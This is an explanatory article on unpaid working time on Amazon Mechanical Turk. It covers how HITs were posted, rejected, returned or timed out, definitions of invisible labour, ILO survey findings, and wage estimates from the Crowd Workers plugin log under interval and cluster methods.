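# Unpaid working time on Amazon Mechanical Turk and the tools that measured it

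## How Mechanical Turk worked and which hours went unpaid

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon launched in 2005 and closed in 2026, was an online marketplace where businesses and researchers paid people small fixed sums for short tasks that computers did badly, such as labelling images, transcribing audio or answering surveys. Those who posted tasks were called requesters, those who did them were called workers, and each task was called a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. Because the reward for each HIT was fixed, a worker who searched for ten minutes and then worked for three earned the same as one who found the task at once. Searching lowered the worker's hourly wage, but requesters did not pay for that time and had no record of it. Researchers later tried to estimate it with surveys, activity logs and plugins (browser extensions that record what happens on web pages). *Quantifying the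 Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021) estimated that it took up a third of daily working time for the 100 workers observed.

AI developers used the marketplace mainly as a source of training data. Toxtli and colleagues cite, for example, workers who label posts so that Facebook's News Feed will not recommend hate speech, and workers who transcribe audio for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. The Allen Institute for AI used Mechanical Turk to build datasets of common-sense knowledge, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Developers also sent work to people when an AI system failed or when they wanted a person to check its output. Customers of SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, could send both labelling jobs and reviews directly to Mechanical Turk workers.

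Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026, according to the banner on its *FAQs* for workers and requesters. It closed the platform permanently on 30 September 2026. Amazon gave requesters until 30 October to approve or reject the work they already held, after which it would approve the rest automatically, according to its *FAQs* (2026) on the closure.

### One task from posting to payment

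A requester wrote a title, a description and the task itself, then chose a reward and how many workers could each complete a copy, which Amazon called an assignment. According to Amazon's *HIT attributes*, the requester also set three time limits: how long the HIT stayed available, how long a worker had to finish after accepting it, and how long the requester could review a submission before Amazon approved it automatically. On top of the reward, Amazon charged a fee of 20%, or 40% for HITs with ten or more assignments, with a minimum of one cent, according to its *Pricing*. Neither the reward nor the fee depended on how long the worker took.

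The requester could also restrict who was eligible. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* describes the usual filters, which were a worker's location, number of approved HITs, and approval rate (the share of reviewed submissions that were approved). Another filter was Masters status, which Amazon granted using statistical models that drew on approval rates, length of service and variety of work. Workers could not apply for it, and Amazon could withdraw it if their performance fell.

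A worker's unpaid time began with the search for tasks. Workers filtered or scanned the site's list of HITs for ones that looked legitimate and paid decently, and they could preview a HIT before accepting it. By default, they could preview even HITs they weren't eligible for, so a worker could read one through and still be unable to accept it without first requesting a qualification. Searching and previewing were unpaid, even when they led to a task.

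Accepting a HIT reserved it for the worker and started a timer. If the worker didn't submit it within the time the requester had set, such as 300 seconds, the assignment expired and Amazon offered it to someone else. The first worker earned nothing for a timed-out task, even if it was nearly complete. Turkopticon's *Basics of how to be a good requester*, written by a workers' advocacy group, asked requesters to set limits far above the expected duration, because browsers crash and workers get phone calls or need the toilet.

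Workers could also return a task. Amazon told them to return any HIT they could not complete correctly and assured them that doing so would not affect their rating, but they were not paid for the time they had already spent on it. Turkopticon describes workers who return a survey in protest as their effective pay rate falls, and so lose the whole reward. The later a worker discovered that a task was longer than advertised, the more time went unpaid if they returned it, which gave workers a reason to finish badly paid tasks.

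After a worker submitted a task, the requester had up to 30 days to approve or reject it, and until then the worker could not know whether the time had earned anything. Approval released the reward, though Amazon held a new worker's earnings until at least ten days after the first submission. Time spent checking the earnings page or writing to a requester about a rejection was working time, but the wait itself was not.

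Amazon's written rules gave workers some protection against rejections but little means of using it. Under the *Participation Agreement*, requesters promised not to reject work without good cause, but a rejection cancelled the payment and Amazon took no responsibility for resolving disputes. In *Approving and rejecting work*, Amazon advised requesters, but did not require them, to reject work only when a worker had clearly made no effort, and not for an honest misreading of unclear instructions. The *Participation Agreement* also gave requesters ownership of work as soon as workers performed it, under a clause that made no exception for rejected tasks.

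A rejection could also limit a worker's future work, because requesters filtered workers by approval rate. Amazon's own example of a filter required 95%. A worker with 95 approvals out of 100 reviewed tasks would fall to 94.1% after one more rejection, and would then need 19 approvals in a row to get back to 95%. Until then, the worker couldn't accept any HIT with that filter and would probably take longer to find one they could accept. Newcomers had some protection, because Amazon treated a worker's rate as 100% until they had submitted 100 assignments.

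An accepted task therefore ended in one of four ways:

| Outcome | What ended the task | Reward | Appeared in the requester's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | The requester approved it, or the review period ran out | Paid | Yes |
| Rejected | The requester refused to pay | None | Yes |
| Returned | The worker gave it back unsubmitted | None | No |
| Timed out | The deadline passed before submission | None | No |

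The last column follows from Amazon's *Retrieving results*, which lists three states for an assignment in the requester's data: submitted, approved or rejected. A requester who wanted to check workers' hourly earnings could look up when each worker had accepted and submitted a task, but the results did not include searches, previews, returns or time-outs.

### What "invisible labour" means

The term "invisible work" is older than online task work. Kaplan Daniels (1987) argued in *Invisible Work* that people ordinarily recognise as work only what someone is paid to do, so housework and much of the effort of maintaining institutions go unrecognised. By that standard, searching for HITs was not work, because nobody paid for it, although no worker could earn without it. Star and Strauss (1999) added in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People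 see it through indicators, such as a finished object or a tired body, and the choice of indicator is open to negotiation. On Mechanical Turk, the requester's main indicator was the submitted answer.

Later writers applied the term "invisible labour" to so many kinds of work that Hatton (2017), in *Mechanisms of invisibility*, found little agreement on what it meant. Research on Mechanical Turk adopted the definition in *Invisible Labor* (Crain, Cherry and Poster, 2016), as quoted by Toxtli and colleagues. It covers unpaid activities that workers do within paid employment because employers openly or tacitly require them. The activities must be crucial to earning an income, keeping a job or advancing a career, and employers, consumers, the law and even the workers themselves tend to overlook them.

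This definition fits Mechanical Turk imperfectly, because the Participation Agreement made workers independent contractors, employed by neither Amazon nor the requester. Meluso, Casari and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, had a similar problem with volunteer programmers and dropped the condition of paid employment. They count labour as invisible if it is not fully visible or not properly compensated. That is too broad for Mechanical Turk, because all the time spent on a badly paid HIT would count. A narrower definition keeps the two conditions that matter for measuring wages: the activity is unpaid, and workers must do it to get, complete or be paid for paid work. Time on rejected, returned and timed-out tasks fits this definition slightly less well, because workers began those tasks expecting a reward, but it still counts as unpaid because it took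 up working hours and earned nothing.

Writers on AI often use "invisible" in a different sense, to mean that the people who use an AI product do not know that human workers helped to make it. Star and Strauss's framework separates the two senses. In one of their cases, people see the product but not the worker, as when someone talks to a voice assistant that hired transcribers helped to train. In another, people see the worker but not the background work, which is closer to the position of a requester who sees a worker's answer but not the search before it. Unpaid time affects the calculation of wages, whether or not users know about the workers. A transcriber unknown to Alexa users could still receive full pay for every minute, and publishing all the transcribers' names would not have paid them for any of their searches.

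### The two formulas

Two quantities recur in the research. The unpaid share is the part of all working time that earned nothing:

unpaid share = unpaid time ÷ (paid time + unpaid time)

The effective hourly wage spreads the earnings over the same total:

effective hourly wage = earnings ÷ (paid time + unpaid time)

Suppose a worker earns $6 in 60 paid minutes and spends another 20 minutes searching for tasks and checking payments. Over the full 80 minutes, the effective hourly wage is $4.50 and the unpaid share is 25%. Dividing the 20 unpaid minutes by the 60 paid minutes instead gives 33%, which is unpaid time as a percentage of paid time. These percentages are easy to confuse when comparing studies.

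This worker made $6 per hour of paid time. Unpaid time was 25% of the total, so including it lowers the hourly wage by 25%, to $4.50. These two percentages are always equal for one worker over one period. In a group, the median wage may fall by a different percentage than the median unpaid share, because the worker with the median wage and the worker with the median unpaid share are usually different people.

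### Disputed minutes

Both results depend on which activities count towards the total, and researchers disagree about several. The most common of these is reading instructions. Gray and Suri, whose book *Ghost Work* drew on interviews with online task workers, class it as invisible labour, while other researchers treat it as part of the paid task. Toxtli and colleagues detected it but counted it as neither. There is a fair case for calling it paid, since the fixed reward covers the whole task and a worker cannot do the task without knowing what it is. Toxtli and colleagues object that requesters paid no wage for the reading, though a fixed reward did not pay separately for the typing either.

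The choice has a measurable effect. If ten of the 60 paid minutes in the example went on instructions, the three treatments give these results:

| Treatment of the ten minutes | Unpaid share | Effective hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as paid | 25% | $4.50 |
| Counted as unpaid | 37.5% | $4.50 |
| Left out | 29% | $5.14 |

The effective hourly wage is a more reliable figure than the unpaid share of working time, provided that researchers count every working minute. Reclassifying minutes as paid or unpaid changes the share but not the wage, while omitting them raises the wage.

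Short breaks raise the same problem, and Toxtli and colleagues handled them the same way. The task's clock kept running when a worker took a break in the middle of an accepted task, so a requester who looked only at the acceptance and submission times would have counted the break as work. Amazon warned requesters that workers might step away from the computer during a task. A two-minute pause between long batches of labelling is arguably part of the job, and an hour's lunch with a task left open is harder to defend as working time, but there is no obvious cutoff between them.

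Waiting time can change the figures the most. One worker might refresh the list of tasks for 40 minutes, while another cooks dinner with an alert switched on, ready to run to the keyboard. Neither is earning, but the second can use some of the time for something else. Toxtli and colleagues' plugin counted only periods when the worker was active on a Mechanical Turk page, which would exclude most of the cooking. Adding those 40 minutes to the original example would double the unpaid share to 50% and cut the effective wage to $3 an hour. The law uses separate tests to decide whether such waiting counts as working time.

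Time spent learning is even harder to assign to a particular period. *Your first 1000 HITs*, an online beginners' guide by a worker writing as jklmnop (2015), covered scripts, the dashboard, qualifications, the first ten days, the difference between surveys and batches, and record-keeping. Studying it could count as invisible labour under Crain and colleagues' definition, which includes furthering a career. Under the narrower definition, studying counts only to the extent that a worker needed the knowledge to get or complete tasks, and much of it was plainly useful for that. But the benefit might be spread over years of later work, so a researcher who observes someone for one week has no good way to decide how much study time to count when calculating that week's wage.

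## What workers report in interviews and surveys

Researchers first learned about unpaid work on Mechanical Turk largely from workers. Some researchers read workers' forums or visited workers at home to find out what they did besides paid tasks. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, later surveyed workers about their earnings and unpaid hours.

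### What workers did without pay

*Being A Turker* (Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues, 2014) is a study of Turker Nation, a forum where Mechanical Turk workers exchanged advice. One of the researchers was a member for seven months and spent more than 200 hours reading its public threads, but posted little beyond an introduction, so the workers were talking to each other rather than answering a researcher's questions. The largest part of the forum was about which requesters to work for and which to avoid.

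Martin and colleagues used these threads to describe what they called "the work to make the turking work". Workers looked for HITs, watched for new ones, checked requesters' reputations, practised particular kinds of tasks, adjusted their computers and browsers, and kept records. Before committing to a batch of HITs, workers often found out what the task involved, how long it took and how soon they could get faster at it, then converted the reward into an hourly rate. They earned nothing from this effort unless it led to better tasks.

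Newcomers had the most to learn, and they also had the least choice of tasks because the better work required a high approval rate and a record of 1,000 or even 5,000 HITs. Many took poorly paid HITs to qualify. Some also took them to save time, including one worker who did low-paid HITs in front of the television when he didn't feel like spending an hour searching.

His choice shows why the unpaid share is a poor guide to how well a worker is doing. Suppose one worker does $3-an-hour HITs without searching, while another searches for half an hour to find an hour's work at $8. The second worker has an unpaid share of 33%, compared with zero for the first, but earns $5.33 an hour instead of $3.

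Martin and colleagues could not tell from the forum how much time any of this took. In a thread about 2012 earnings, workers reported making from about $50 to about $15,000 for the year, but their hours were unknown. The worker who made $14,476.93 would have earned $6.96 an hour if she worked 40 hours a week all year, and $4.64 if she worked 60. Most of the forum's users were American, and the researchers limited their claims to its members.

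The time difference was a further problem for Indian workers. *Understanding Indian Crowdworkers* (Gupta, Crabtree and colleagues, 2014) draws on 68 short surveys, 29 interviews and 12 observations, typically in family homes or hostels, over five months of 2013. The workers had noticed that large batches of HITs appeared late at night in India, presumably during American office hours. A recent graduate in Hyderabad started at about seven in the evening and usually stopped at one or two in the morning, but carried on until three or four if a new batch arrived. A student in the same city had looked for work in the mornings and found nothing.

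People who worked more than 40 hours a week told Gupta and colleagues that they could not have done it without their families, who cooked for them and took over their chores. This help was also unpaid labour in the ordinary sense, but the relatives who gave it had no Mechanical Turk accounts, so estimates of workers' own hours do not include it.

Workers also had to work to maintain their reputations, which Gupta, Martin and colleagues (2014) examined in a second paper on India, *Turk-Life in India*. A good reputation could save time. Martin, O'Neill and colleagues (2016) compared American and Indian workers in *Turking in a Global Labour Market* and noted that workers with Masters status could skip the captchas (puzzles that prove a user is human) on many tasks. Skipping them saved a good deal of time in a long batch of repetitive HITs.

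Workers shared some of the unpaid work. For *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016), Gray, Ali and colleagues collected 1,364 surveys from workers on four platforms and interviewed 118 people in India, 62 of whom used Mechanical Turk. They found that workers helped friends open accounts, warned each other about scams, and passed on news of good tasks by phone, on Facebook or in person. This help saved recipients time but took up some of the helpers' own time, for which they earned nothing.

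Gray and colleagues also compared the forums to an office break room, where workers went to complain and sympathise with each other. That makes forum time hard to classify. An hour there might include ten minutes of checking a requester's reputation and fifty of conversation, and a worker estimating their unpaid hours may not remember how the time was split.

### Costs that moved from firms to workers

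Gray and Siddharth Suri, a co-author of that paper, later made a broader argument from this research in *Ghost Work* (2019), a book about the human labour behind many apps and websites. They devoted a chapter to the "hidden costs" of this labour. Their argument rests on what economists call transaction costs, the costs of finding someone to trade with, agreeing terms and making sure that both sides deliver. A conventional employer bears many of these costs. It pays for recruitment and training, and it usually pays its staff for idle time between jobs.

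Workers on task platforms bore most of the transaction costs. A review of Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's book *Ghost Work* in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, lists unpaid time spent searching for tasks and vetting the people who offer them, along with self-training and managing one's reputation. Suri told GeekWire that he was surprised by how much of the transaction costs had fallen on workers, and most of all by hyper-vigilance, the need to keep watching for work.

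*Income security in the on-demand economy* (Berg, 2016) describes CastingWords, a transcription company that was once the largest requester on Mechanical Turk. Its co-founder said that its entire workforce was on the platform. Transcription companies had traditionally employed trained staff, whose wages would have covered the time they spent learning the job or waiting for the next recording. CastingWords paid for transcripts, and its workers had to find the HITs without pay.

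Workers had to be vigilant largely because so few requesters supplied most of the work. According to figures Berg cites, 1% of requesters posted more than half of all tasks by value. When one of them released a batch, workers around the world competed for it, and anyone away from the screen could miss it. Workers on other platforms had the same experience. One user of Clickworker, a German platform, said you could "literally miss earning money by seconds".

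Requesters could also avoid the cost of handling disputes. *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018) quotes a large requester who told the researcher Lilly Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the worker's pay. Ignoring complaints made financial sense for such a requester. The worker lost the time spent writing the email, and often the reward as well.

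Working from home also saved workers money and time, so their unpaid time may not all have been a loss. A parent of five told the ILO that she averaged only four or five dollars an hour on Mechanical Turk, but that it evened out because she did not have to pay for petrol, work clothes or day care. Martin and colleagues found that workers valued being free of supervision and able to choose their hours. These benefits help explain why people accepted the terms, but they came from working at home, so workers would have kept them if requesters had paid for time spent searching for tasks or if Amazon had made searching quicker.

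Some of the unpaid time was also wasted on duplicated work. If a thousand workers each spend five minutes finding out whether a requester pays honestly, they spend more than 80 hours in total, when the platform could have checked once for everyone. Forums and rating tools reduced this duplication, but workers had to build and maintain them.

### How many hours, and what they did to pay

The ILO ran its first survey in November and December 2015 on Mechanical Turk and a similar platform, CrowdFlower, and obtained 1,167 usable responses, 814 of them from Mechanical Turk. The ILO asked respondents how much they earned from online task work in a typical week, and how many hours they spent on paid tasks and on unpaid activities such as searching for tasks, taking qualification tests or checking up on requesters. Berg reported averages of 21.8 paid hours and 6.6 unpaid hours, an unpaid share of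 23%.

People whose main job was this work reported 9 unpaid hours a week, compared with 5.2 for everyone else. They also did more paid work, so unpaid time was only a slightly larger share of their working time, at 25% compared with 22%. These averages provide no evidence that experience or full-time commitment made searching more efficient.

The ILO repeated the survey in 2017 on five platforms, adding Clickworker, Microworkers and Prolific, which specialises in research studies. The 2017 survey had 2,350 usable responses, 489 of them from Mechanical Turk. The ILO's total of 3,500 workers in 75 countries combines both years.

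The best-known result of the 2017 survey is that workers spent 20 minutes on unpaid activities for every hour of *paid* work. Berg and colleagues based this on weekly averages of 18.6 paid hours and 6.2 unpaid hours, which means 25% of working time was unpaid. Elsewhere they describe the 20 minutes as "roughly one-third" of additional time, meaning a third on top of paid time. This is easy to confuse with the estimate by Toxtli and colleagues that a third of all working time was unpaid, which would be 30 unpaid minutes per paid hour.

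The survey's definition of unpaid work included searching for tasks, taking qualification tests, reading about requesters on forums, writing to them, leaving reviews, and time spent on tasks that the requester rejected or the worker never submitted. In one place, however, Berg and colleagues write as if workers spent all 20 minutes searching.

Failed tasks could account for a large part of the unpaid time on some platforms. A Clickworker user told ILO interviewers that one job in every eight or ten broke down halfway, when the connection dropped or a page did not load, and had to be started again without pay. Another complained about surveys that screened people out after they had answered nearly all the questions.

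To see how unpaid time affected pay, Berg and colleagues calculated each respondent's hourly earnings twice, first over paid hours only and then over all hours. The medians for 2017, in US dollars, were:

| Workers | Per paid hour | Per hour, paid and unpaid | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, United States | 7.50 | 5.63 | 25% |
| Mechanical Turk, India | 2.14 | 1.67 | 22% |
| Prolific | 4.55 | 3.56 | 22% |
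| Clickworker | 3.19 | 2.13 | 33% |
| CrowdFlower | 1.50 | 1.11 | 26% |
| Microworkers | 1.60 | 1.01 | 37% |
| All platforms | 3.00 | 2.16 | 28% |

Berg and colleagues found that 48% of American workers on Mechanical Turk earned less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, counting only paid hours. The share rose to 64% when unpaid hours were included.

In the same figures, unpaid time accounts for only part of the low pay. Three-quarters of the American workers who earned less than the minimum wage would have done so even without any unpaid time, because the rewards were too low. Location made a larger difference, as counting unpaid time lowered the American median by $1.87, while the gap between the American and Indian medians was $3.96. Berg and colleagues attribute part of that gap to requesters who reserved their better-paid tasks for workers in the United States.

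### What respondents could remember

All of these figures depend on people's estimates of a typical week. About 1% of respondents in 2015 and 2% in 2017 reported working more than the 168 hours in a week. Berg and colleagues removed them, along with people whose answers about their best, worst and average weeks contradicted each other, and capped the remaining answers at 125 hours. These checks would not have removed plausible mistakes, such as a worker remembering five hours of searching after spending ten.

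The averages also depended on how the ILO treated extreme answers. For Indian workers on Mechanical Turk in 2015, Berg reported mean pay of $3.17 an hour, counting both paid and unpaid work, but the 2018 report gave $2.95 after trimming the data differently. The median hardly changed, from $1.65 to $1.66, so it is the safer figure to use.

Errors in reported hours affect the calculated wage as well as the unpaid share. In the 2017 Mechanical Turk data, workers who reported ten more hours a week than similar workers had about 12% lower hourly pay. People who worked long hours may have had to accept worse tasks. But hourly pay is earnings divided by reported hours, so anyone who overstated their hours would also appear to earn less per hour. Separating these explanations requires a record of the same person's time that is independent of the survey, such as one from a plugin.

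Respondents also had to decide what counted as work. The ILO's examples of unpaid activities did not include waiting time, so some workers may have counted it and others not. This could change the totals considerably, because workers may have spent a lot of time waiting for tasks. In 2017, 88% of respondents wanted more online task work, by an average of 11.6 hours a week, and the most common reason they gave for not doing more was a lack of tasks.

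Workers' reports of unpaid time can differ widely between surveys, even for the same platform. In the ILO's 2017 survey, Prolific workers reported 14 unpaid minutes per paid hour, the lowest figure of any platform. In a survey that the German union IG Metall ran at about the same time, most Prolific workers reported spending more than an hour looking for work for every hour they worked. Berg and colleagues report both results without reconciling them.

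Part of the difference may come from what each survey asked about. The ILO asked about all online task work, and more than half of the people it recruited through Prolific had also used other platforms in the previous month. Its 14-minute figure therefore covers Prolific users' whole working week, including time on sites where tasks may have been easier to find. The union asked about experiences on each platform because it wanted to rate them individually. Its survey was also much smaller, with 256 respondents across all platforms. Neither result is a reliable measure of unpaid time on Prolific, and the ILO's comparisons between platforms need the same caution. Mechanical Turk's figures are less affected because fewer of its workers used more than one platform.

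### Who took part

The ILO had no list of all workers from which to draw a random sample, so it posted the survey as a paid task, at various times over several days, for anyone who chose to take it. On Mechanical Turk, it accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 500 completed HITs. This made careless answers less likely but excluded beginners, who, according to Martin and colleagues, were still learning how to find work and avoid bad requesters. The ILO's estimate of the unpaid share of working time is therefore probably too low for new workers.

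Gray and colleagues pointed out that a survey posted as a task also tends to attract people who do surveys for a living. To reach others, they placed a link to their own survey inside image-labelling and email-sorting tasks. After sorting ten emails, for instance, a worker could answer the survey for a bonus. The ILO did not do this in its 2017 survey, where 65% of respondents said they did surveys and experiments, while only 8% did tasks associated with training AI.

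Because of that imbalance, the ILO's figures for both pay and time spent searching could be too high for people who label images for AI. On Mechanical Turk in 2017, people who mainly did surveys earned over a quarter more per hour than otherwise similar people who mainly did the simplest tasks. They may also have spent more time searching, because a survey is usually finished in one sitting and the worker then has to find another, whereas Gupta and colleagues met workers who did hundreds of HITs from one batch at a stretch.

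Interview studies also had selection problems. Gupta and colleagues began with a list of workers who had contacted Xerox after doing tasks for it, usually to ask a question, complain or request more work. Writing to requesters is unpaid work, and these workers may have done more of it than most. Gray and colleagues found some of their interviewees through referrals and discussion forums, which would favour people already in touch with other workers. Their finding that workers helped each other still holds, but this recruitment makes it hard to know how many did.

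Many workers refused to take part in research unless they were paid. *Voices of Workers* (Du and Lease, 2023) analysed 26 discussions on a Reddit forum for Mechanical Turk workers, many of which began with a journalist or researcher asking for interviews. The first person to reply often asked about the fee or suggested posting the request as a HIT. One worker had given the *New York Times* a 70-minute interview without pay. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, paid $7 for an interview and $20 for an observation.

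Workers on the forum also objected that press coverage relied on newcomers who had not yet learned to earn much. One said a skilled worker with the right scripts could make $40 in the time someone else made $4. Another said most high earners stayed away from the forum because they were busy making more than $100 a day. These are individual workers' impressions, but they suggest that forum studies could easily miss high earners.

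The ILO's first survey may also have missed some experienced workers because its pay was low. The part about hours and earnings paid $1 and took about ten minutes on average, or $5.79 an hour. Martin and colleagues had found that experienced workers on Turker Nation avoided tasks that paid less than about $7 an hour.

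## Estimating wages from the times tasks were accepted and submitted

Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, built a plugin called Crowd Workers to help people on Mechanical Turk find better-paid tasks. It logged when each worker accepted and submitted each HIT, and so recorded working time without relying on workers' memories. Researchers later used the log to estimate hourly wages and arrived at the often-quoted figure of about $2 an hour.

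### What the Crowd Workers plugin recorded

Mechanical Turk showed workers the reward for a task but not how long it would take, so they could not compare tasks by hourly pay. Amazon calculated an effective hourly rate but, according to *Crowd-Workers* (Callison-Burch, 2014), showed it only to the requester who had posted the task. Callison-Burch's plugin timed each task from acceptance to submission, calculated hourly pay from that time and the reward, and averaged the results across everyone who had installed it. Workers could sort the available tasks by estimated hourly pay on an accompanying website.

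Callison-Burch also wanted to replace the star ratings that workers gave requesters on Turkopticon with measurements, such as how quickly a requester paid and how much work they rejected. In 2014 the plugin calculated only hourly pay. *Machine Learning Researchers Try to Improve Working Conditions for Amazon's Mechanical Turk* (Tunesi, 2018) reports that the website later included payment times too, and that workers could filter tasks by minimum hourly pay, such as $5.

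*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) analysed the plugin's log from September 2014 to January 2017. The log covered 2,676 workers and 3.8 million HITs, mostly from late 2015 to the end of 2016. For each HIT, it contained the title, requester, reward, required qualifications, and the times when the worker accepted it and submitted or returned it. Researchers could therefore count returned tasks, which never appeared in requesters' results.

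The log had no separate category for timed-out tasks, so they are either missing or recorded as returned. Hara and colleagues also list no field for bonuses, so the estimated wages probably exclude them.

The plugin did not record keystrokes or mouse movements, because these could have revealed personal information. As a result, nobody could tell from the log whether a worker with a task open was working on it. The plugin did not save the content of tasks either, so the researchers could not check whether faster workers made more mistakes.

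CrowdWorkers logged visits to a few other websites, which included Turkopticon, Turker Nation and two Reddit forums, according to its Chrome Web Store listing. Hara and colleagues did not add these visits to working time, so time spent checking requesters' reputations counted only if the worker had a task open.

### The interval and cluster methods

The simplest way to measure working time from such a log is to add up how long each task was open, from acceptance to submission or return. Hara and colleagues call this the interval method. It counts the same time more than once when a worker had accepted several tasks at once, as many did to stop others from taking them. It also leaves out any time between tasks.

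An invented example shows both problems. A worker accepts one task, reserves another while still working on it, and then does a third. After searching for five and a half minutes, the worker accepts a fourth task and gives it back:

| Task | Accepted | Submitted or returned | Minutes open | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | 10:06 | 6 | $0.40 |
| 2 | 10:02 | 10:10 | 8 | $0.40 |
| 3 | 10:10:30 | 10:14:30 | 4 | $0.20 |
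| 4 | 10:20 | 10:22 (returned) | 2 | $0 |

The interval method gives 20 minutes of work and a wage of $3 an hour. It counts the four minutes from 10:02 to 10:06 twice, because two tasks were open, and omits the six minutes when no task was open.

The cluster method avoids the double-counting by joining tasks into sessions. It puts two tasks in the same session if they overlap or if the gap between them is shorter than a threshold, D. The wage for a session is:

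session wage = total rewards in the session ÷ (last submission time − first acceptance time)

To get a worker's overall wage, Hara and colleagues average the session wages, weighting each by its share of the worker's time. The result is the same as dividing the worker's total earnings by the total length of their sessions. For the invented worker, who earned $1, it depends on D as follows:

| Method | Working time | Hourly wage |
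|---|---|---|
| Interval | 20 minutes | $3.00 |
| Cluster, D = 0 | 16 minutes | $3.75 |
| Cluster, D = 1 minute | 16.5 minutes | $3.64 |
| Cluster, D = 10 minutes | 22 minutes | $2.73 |

When the threshold D is zero, only tasks 1 and 2 share a session. A one-minute threshold adds task 3 and the half-minute before it. Only the ten-minute threshold includes the search before task 4.

Hara and colleagues used thresholds of zero and one minute. They chose one minute by counting the sessions that different thresholds produced. Raising the threshold from zero to one minute reduced the number of sessions from 2.56 million to 635,000, and raising it further made much less difference. They used this point, known as the elbow of the curve, as the cutoff, reasoning that most gaps within a working session should be short.

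The elbow is good evidence that most gaps were under a minute, but not that workers had stopped working during the longer ones. *The Gender Wage Gap in an Online Labour Market* (Adams-Prassl, 2021) used data from the same plugin and allowed gaps of up to ten minutes within a session, but it used sessions to study work patterns and did not recalculate wages with the longer threshold.

### Wages per worker, task and requester

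Before calculating wages, Hara and colleagues removed the shortest 5% and longest 5% of submitted tasks. Some of these might have come from automated scripts, or from workers who had forgotten that a task was open. This left 3.47 million HITs and 2,666 workers, with the following hourly wages in US dollars:

| Method | Median per worker | Mean per worker | Median per task or session | Mean per task or session |
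|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 1.77 | 3.13 | 2.54 | 5.66 |
| Cluster, D = 0 | 2.11 | 3.48 | 3.18 | 6.19 |
| Cluster, D = 1 minute | 1.99 | 3.32 | 1.77 | 4.80 |

The median worker's wage under the interval method and the median session's wage under the one-minute cluster method are both $1.77, by coincidence.

The interval method put 111 workers, or 4%, above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. One of them had done 94,608 tasks, but at least half had done 12 or fewer, so a few well-paid surveys could have put them in this group. Many of the other workers' wage estimates are also based on little data, since the median worker had about six hours of logged time and had earned $11.90 in total.

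The average requester, by contrast, paid $11.58 an hour. Workers' wages can still be low because every requester counts equally in that average, however few tasks they posted. Suppose nine requesters each post one six-minute task at $12 an hour, and a tenth posts 100 six-minute tasks at $2 an hour. The average requester pays $11 an hour, but a worker who does all 109 tasks earns $2.83 an hour.

The actual market was even more lopsided. In the log, 3,667 requesters had a single HIT each, while one had 405,709. The median requester paid $4.57 an hour, well below the average, so a minority of higher-paying requesters pulled the average up. The requester figures also exclude returned tasks, which lower workers' wages.

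Much of the worst-paid work was transcription. Hara and colleagues searched task descriptions for different kinds of work. The about 314,000 HITs matching "transcribe data" had a median wage of $1.24 an hour, and the 152,000 matching "transcribe image" had a median of $1.13. The nearly 50,000 HITs that involved evaluating videos had a median of $10.30.

Workers could not easily tell from the reward which tasks paid better per hour. Tasks with higher rewards tended to pay more per hour, but reward explained only 18% of the variation in hourly pay between groups of HITs. In a statistical model, a task needed a reward of about 64 cents to reach $7.25 an hour. Qualifications were not much of a guide either, as HITs that required one paid a median of $2.63 an hour, compared with $2.45 for the rest.

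Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, called the $2 figure an outlier. They were all affiliated with CloudResearch, a company that helped researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk. One of their objections was that the median task is a poor measure of income. Someone who does nine tasks for $1 and one for $20 earns an average of $2.90 per task, but the median is $1.

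This is a fair criticism of medians calculated over tasks, such as the $2.54 in the table, but not of medians calculated over workers, because each worker's wage includes their rare well-paid tasks. The total earnings in the log also support a low figure, without using any medians. The 2,666 workers earned an average of $95.96 each, or about $256,000 in total. Dividing this by the 103,030 hours counted using the one-minute cluster method gives $2.48 an hour.

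### Time spent on returned tasks

Hara and colleagues looked for unpaid time in returned tasks, gaps between tasks and rejected tasks. Their results were:

| Source of unpaid time | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Returned tasks | 12.8% of tasks | 45,778 of 143,981 |
| Gaps between tasks, up to one minute | 4.5% of session time | 4,603 of 103,030 |
| Rejected tasks, where the outcome was known | 0.6% of tasks | 240 of 33,370 |

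Returned tasks appear to be by far the largest source of unpaid time. They made up about an eighth of tasks but nearly a third of the hours under the interval method. Those hours would have been worth about $81,000 at $1.77 an hour, or about $332,000 at the federal minimum wage. Hara and colleagues concluded that returning HITs had the biggest effect on hourly wages.

Much of that time may not have been work. The median returned task lasted 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for submitted tasks, which suggests that workers usually gave up quickly. But returned tasks lasted 371 seconds on average, compared with 117 for submitted ones. A few very long records would produce this pattern. If 99 workers each return a task after 28 seconds and another leaves one open for nine and a half hours, the average is about 370 seconds.

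Removing outliers made this problem worse because the researchers removed them only from submitted tasks. If a worker left a task open overnight, the researchers would probably have discarded the record if the worker submitted the task in the morning, but kept all those hours as unpaid time if the worker returned it. If returned tasks had lasted as long on average as the remaining submitted ones, they would have taken about 14,400 hours rather than 45,778.

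The total for returned tasks also counts some hours more than once. The tasks were open for a combined 143,981 hours, but the cluster method with D at zero shows that workers had at least one task open for only 98,427 hours. The difference of 45,554 hours comes from overlapping tasks. About 30% of HITs overlapped with another, and each overlapping session contained eight on average, which fits with workers reserving several tasks and doing them in turn.

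Hara and colleagues do not report how much of this overlap involved returned tasks, but their totals limit the possible range. Submitted tasks were open for 98,202 hours. If they never overlapped with each other, workers would have had only returned tasks open for 225 hours, and nearly all the time on returned tasks would have passed while a submitted task was also open. If submitted tasks overlapped only with each other, returned tasks would have taken up their full 45,778 hours, or 47% of the time when workers had any task open.

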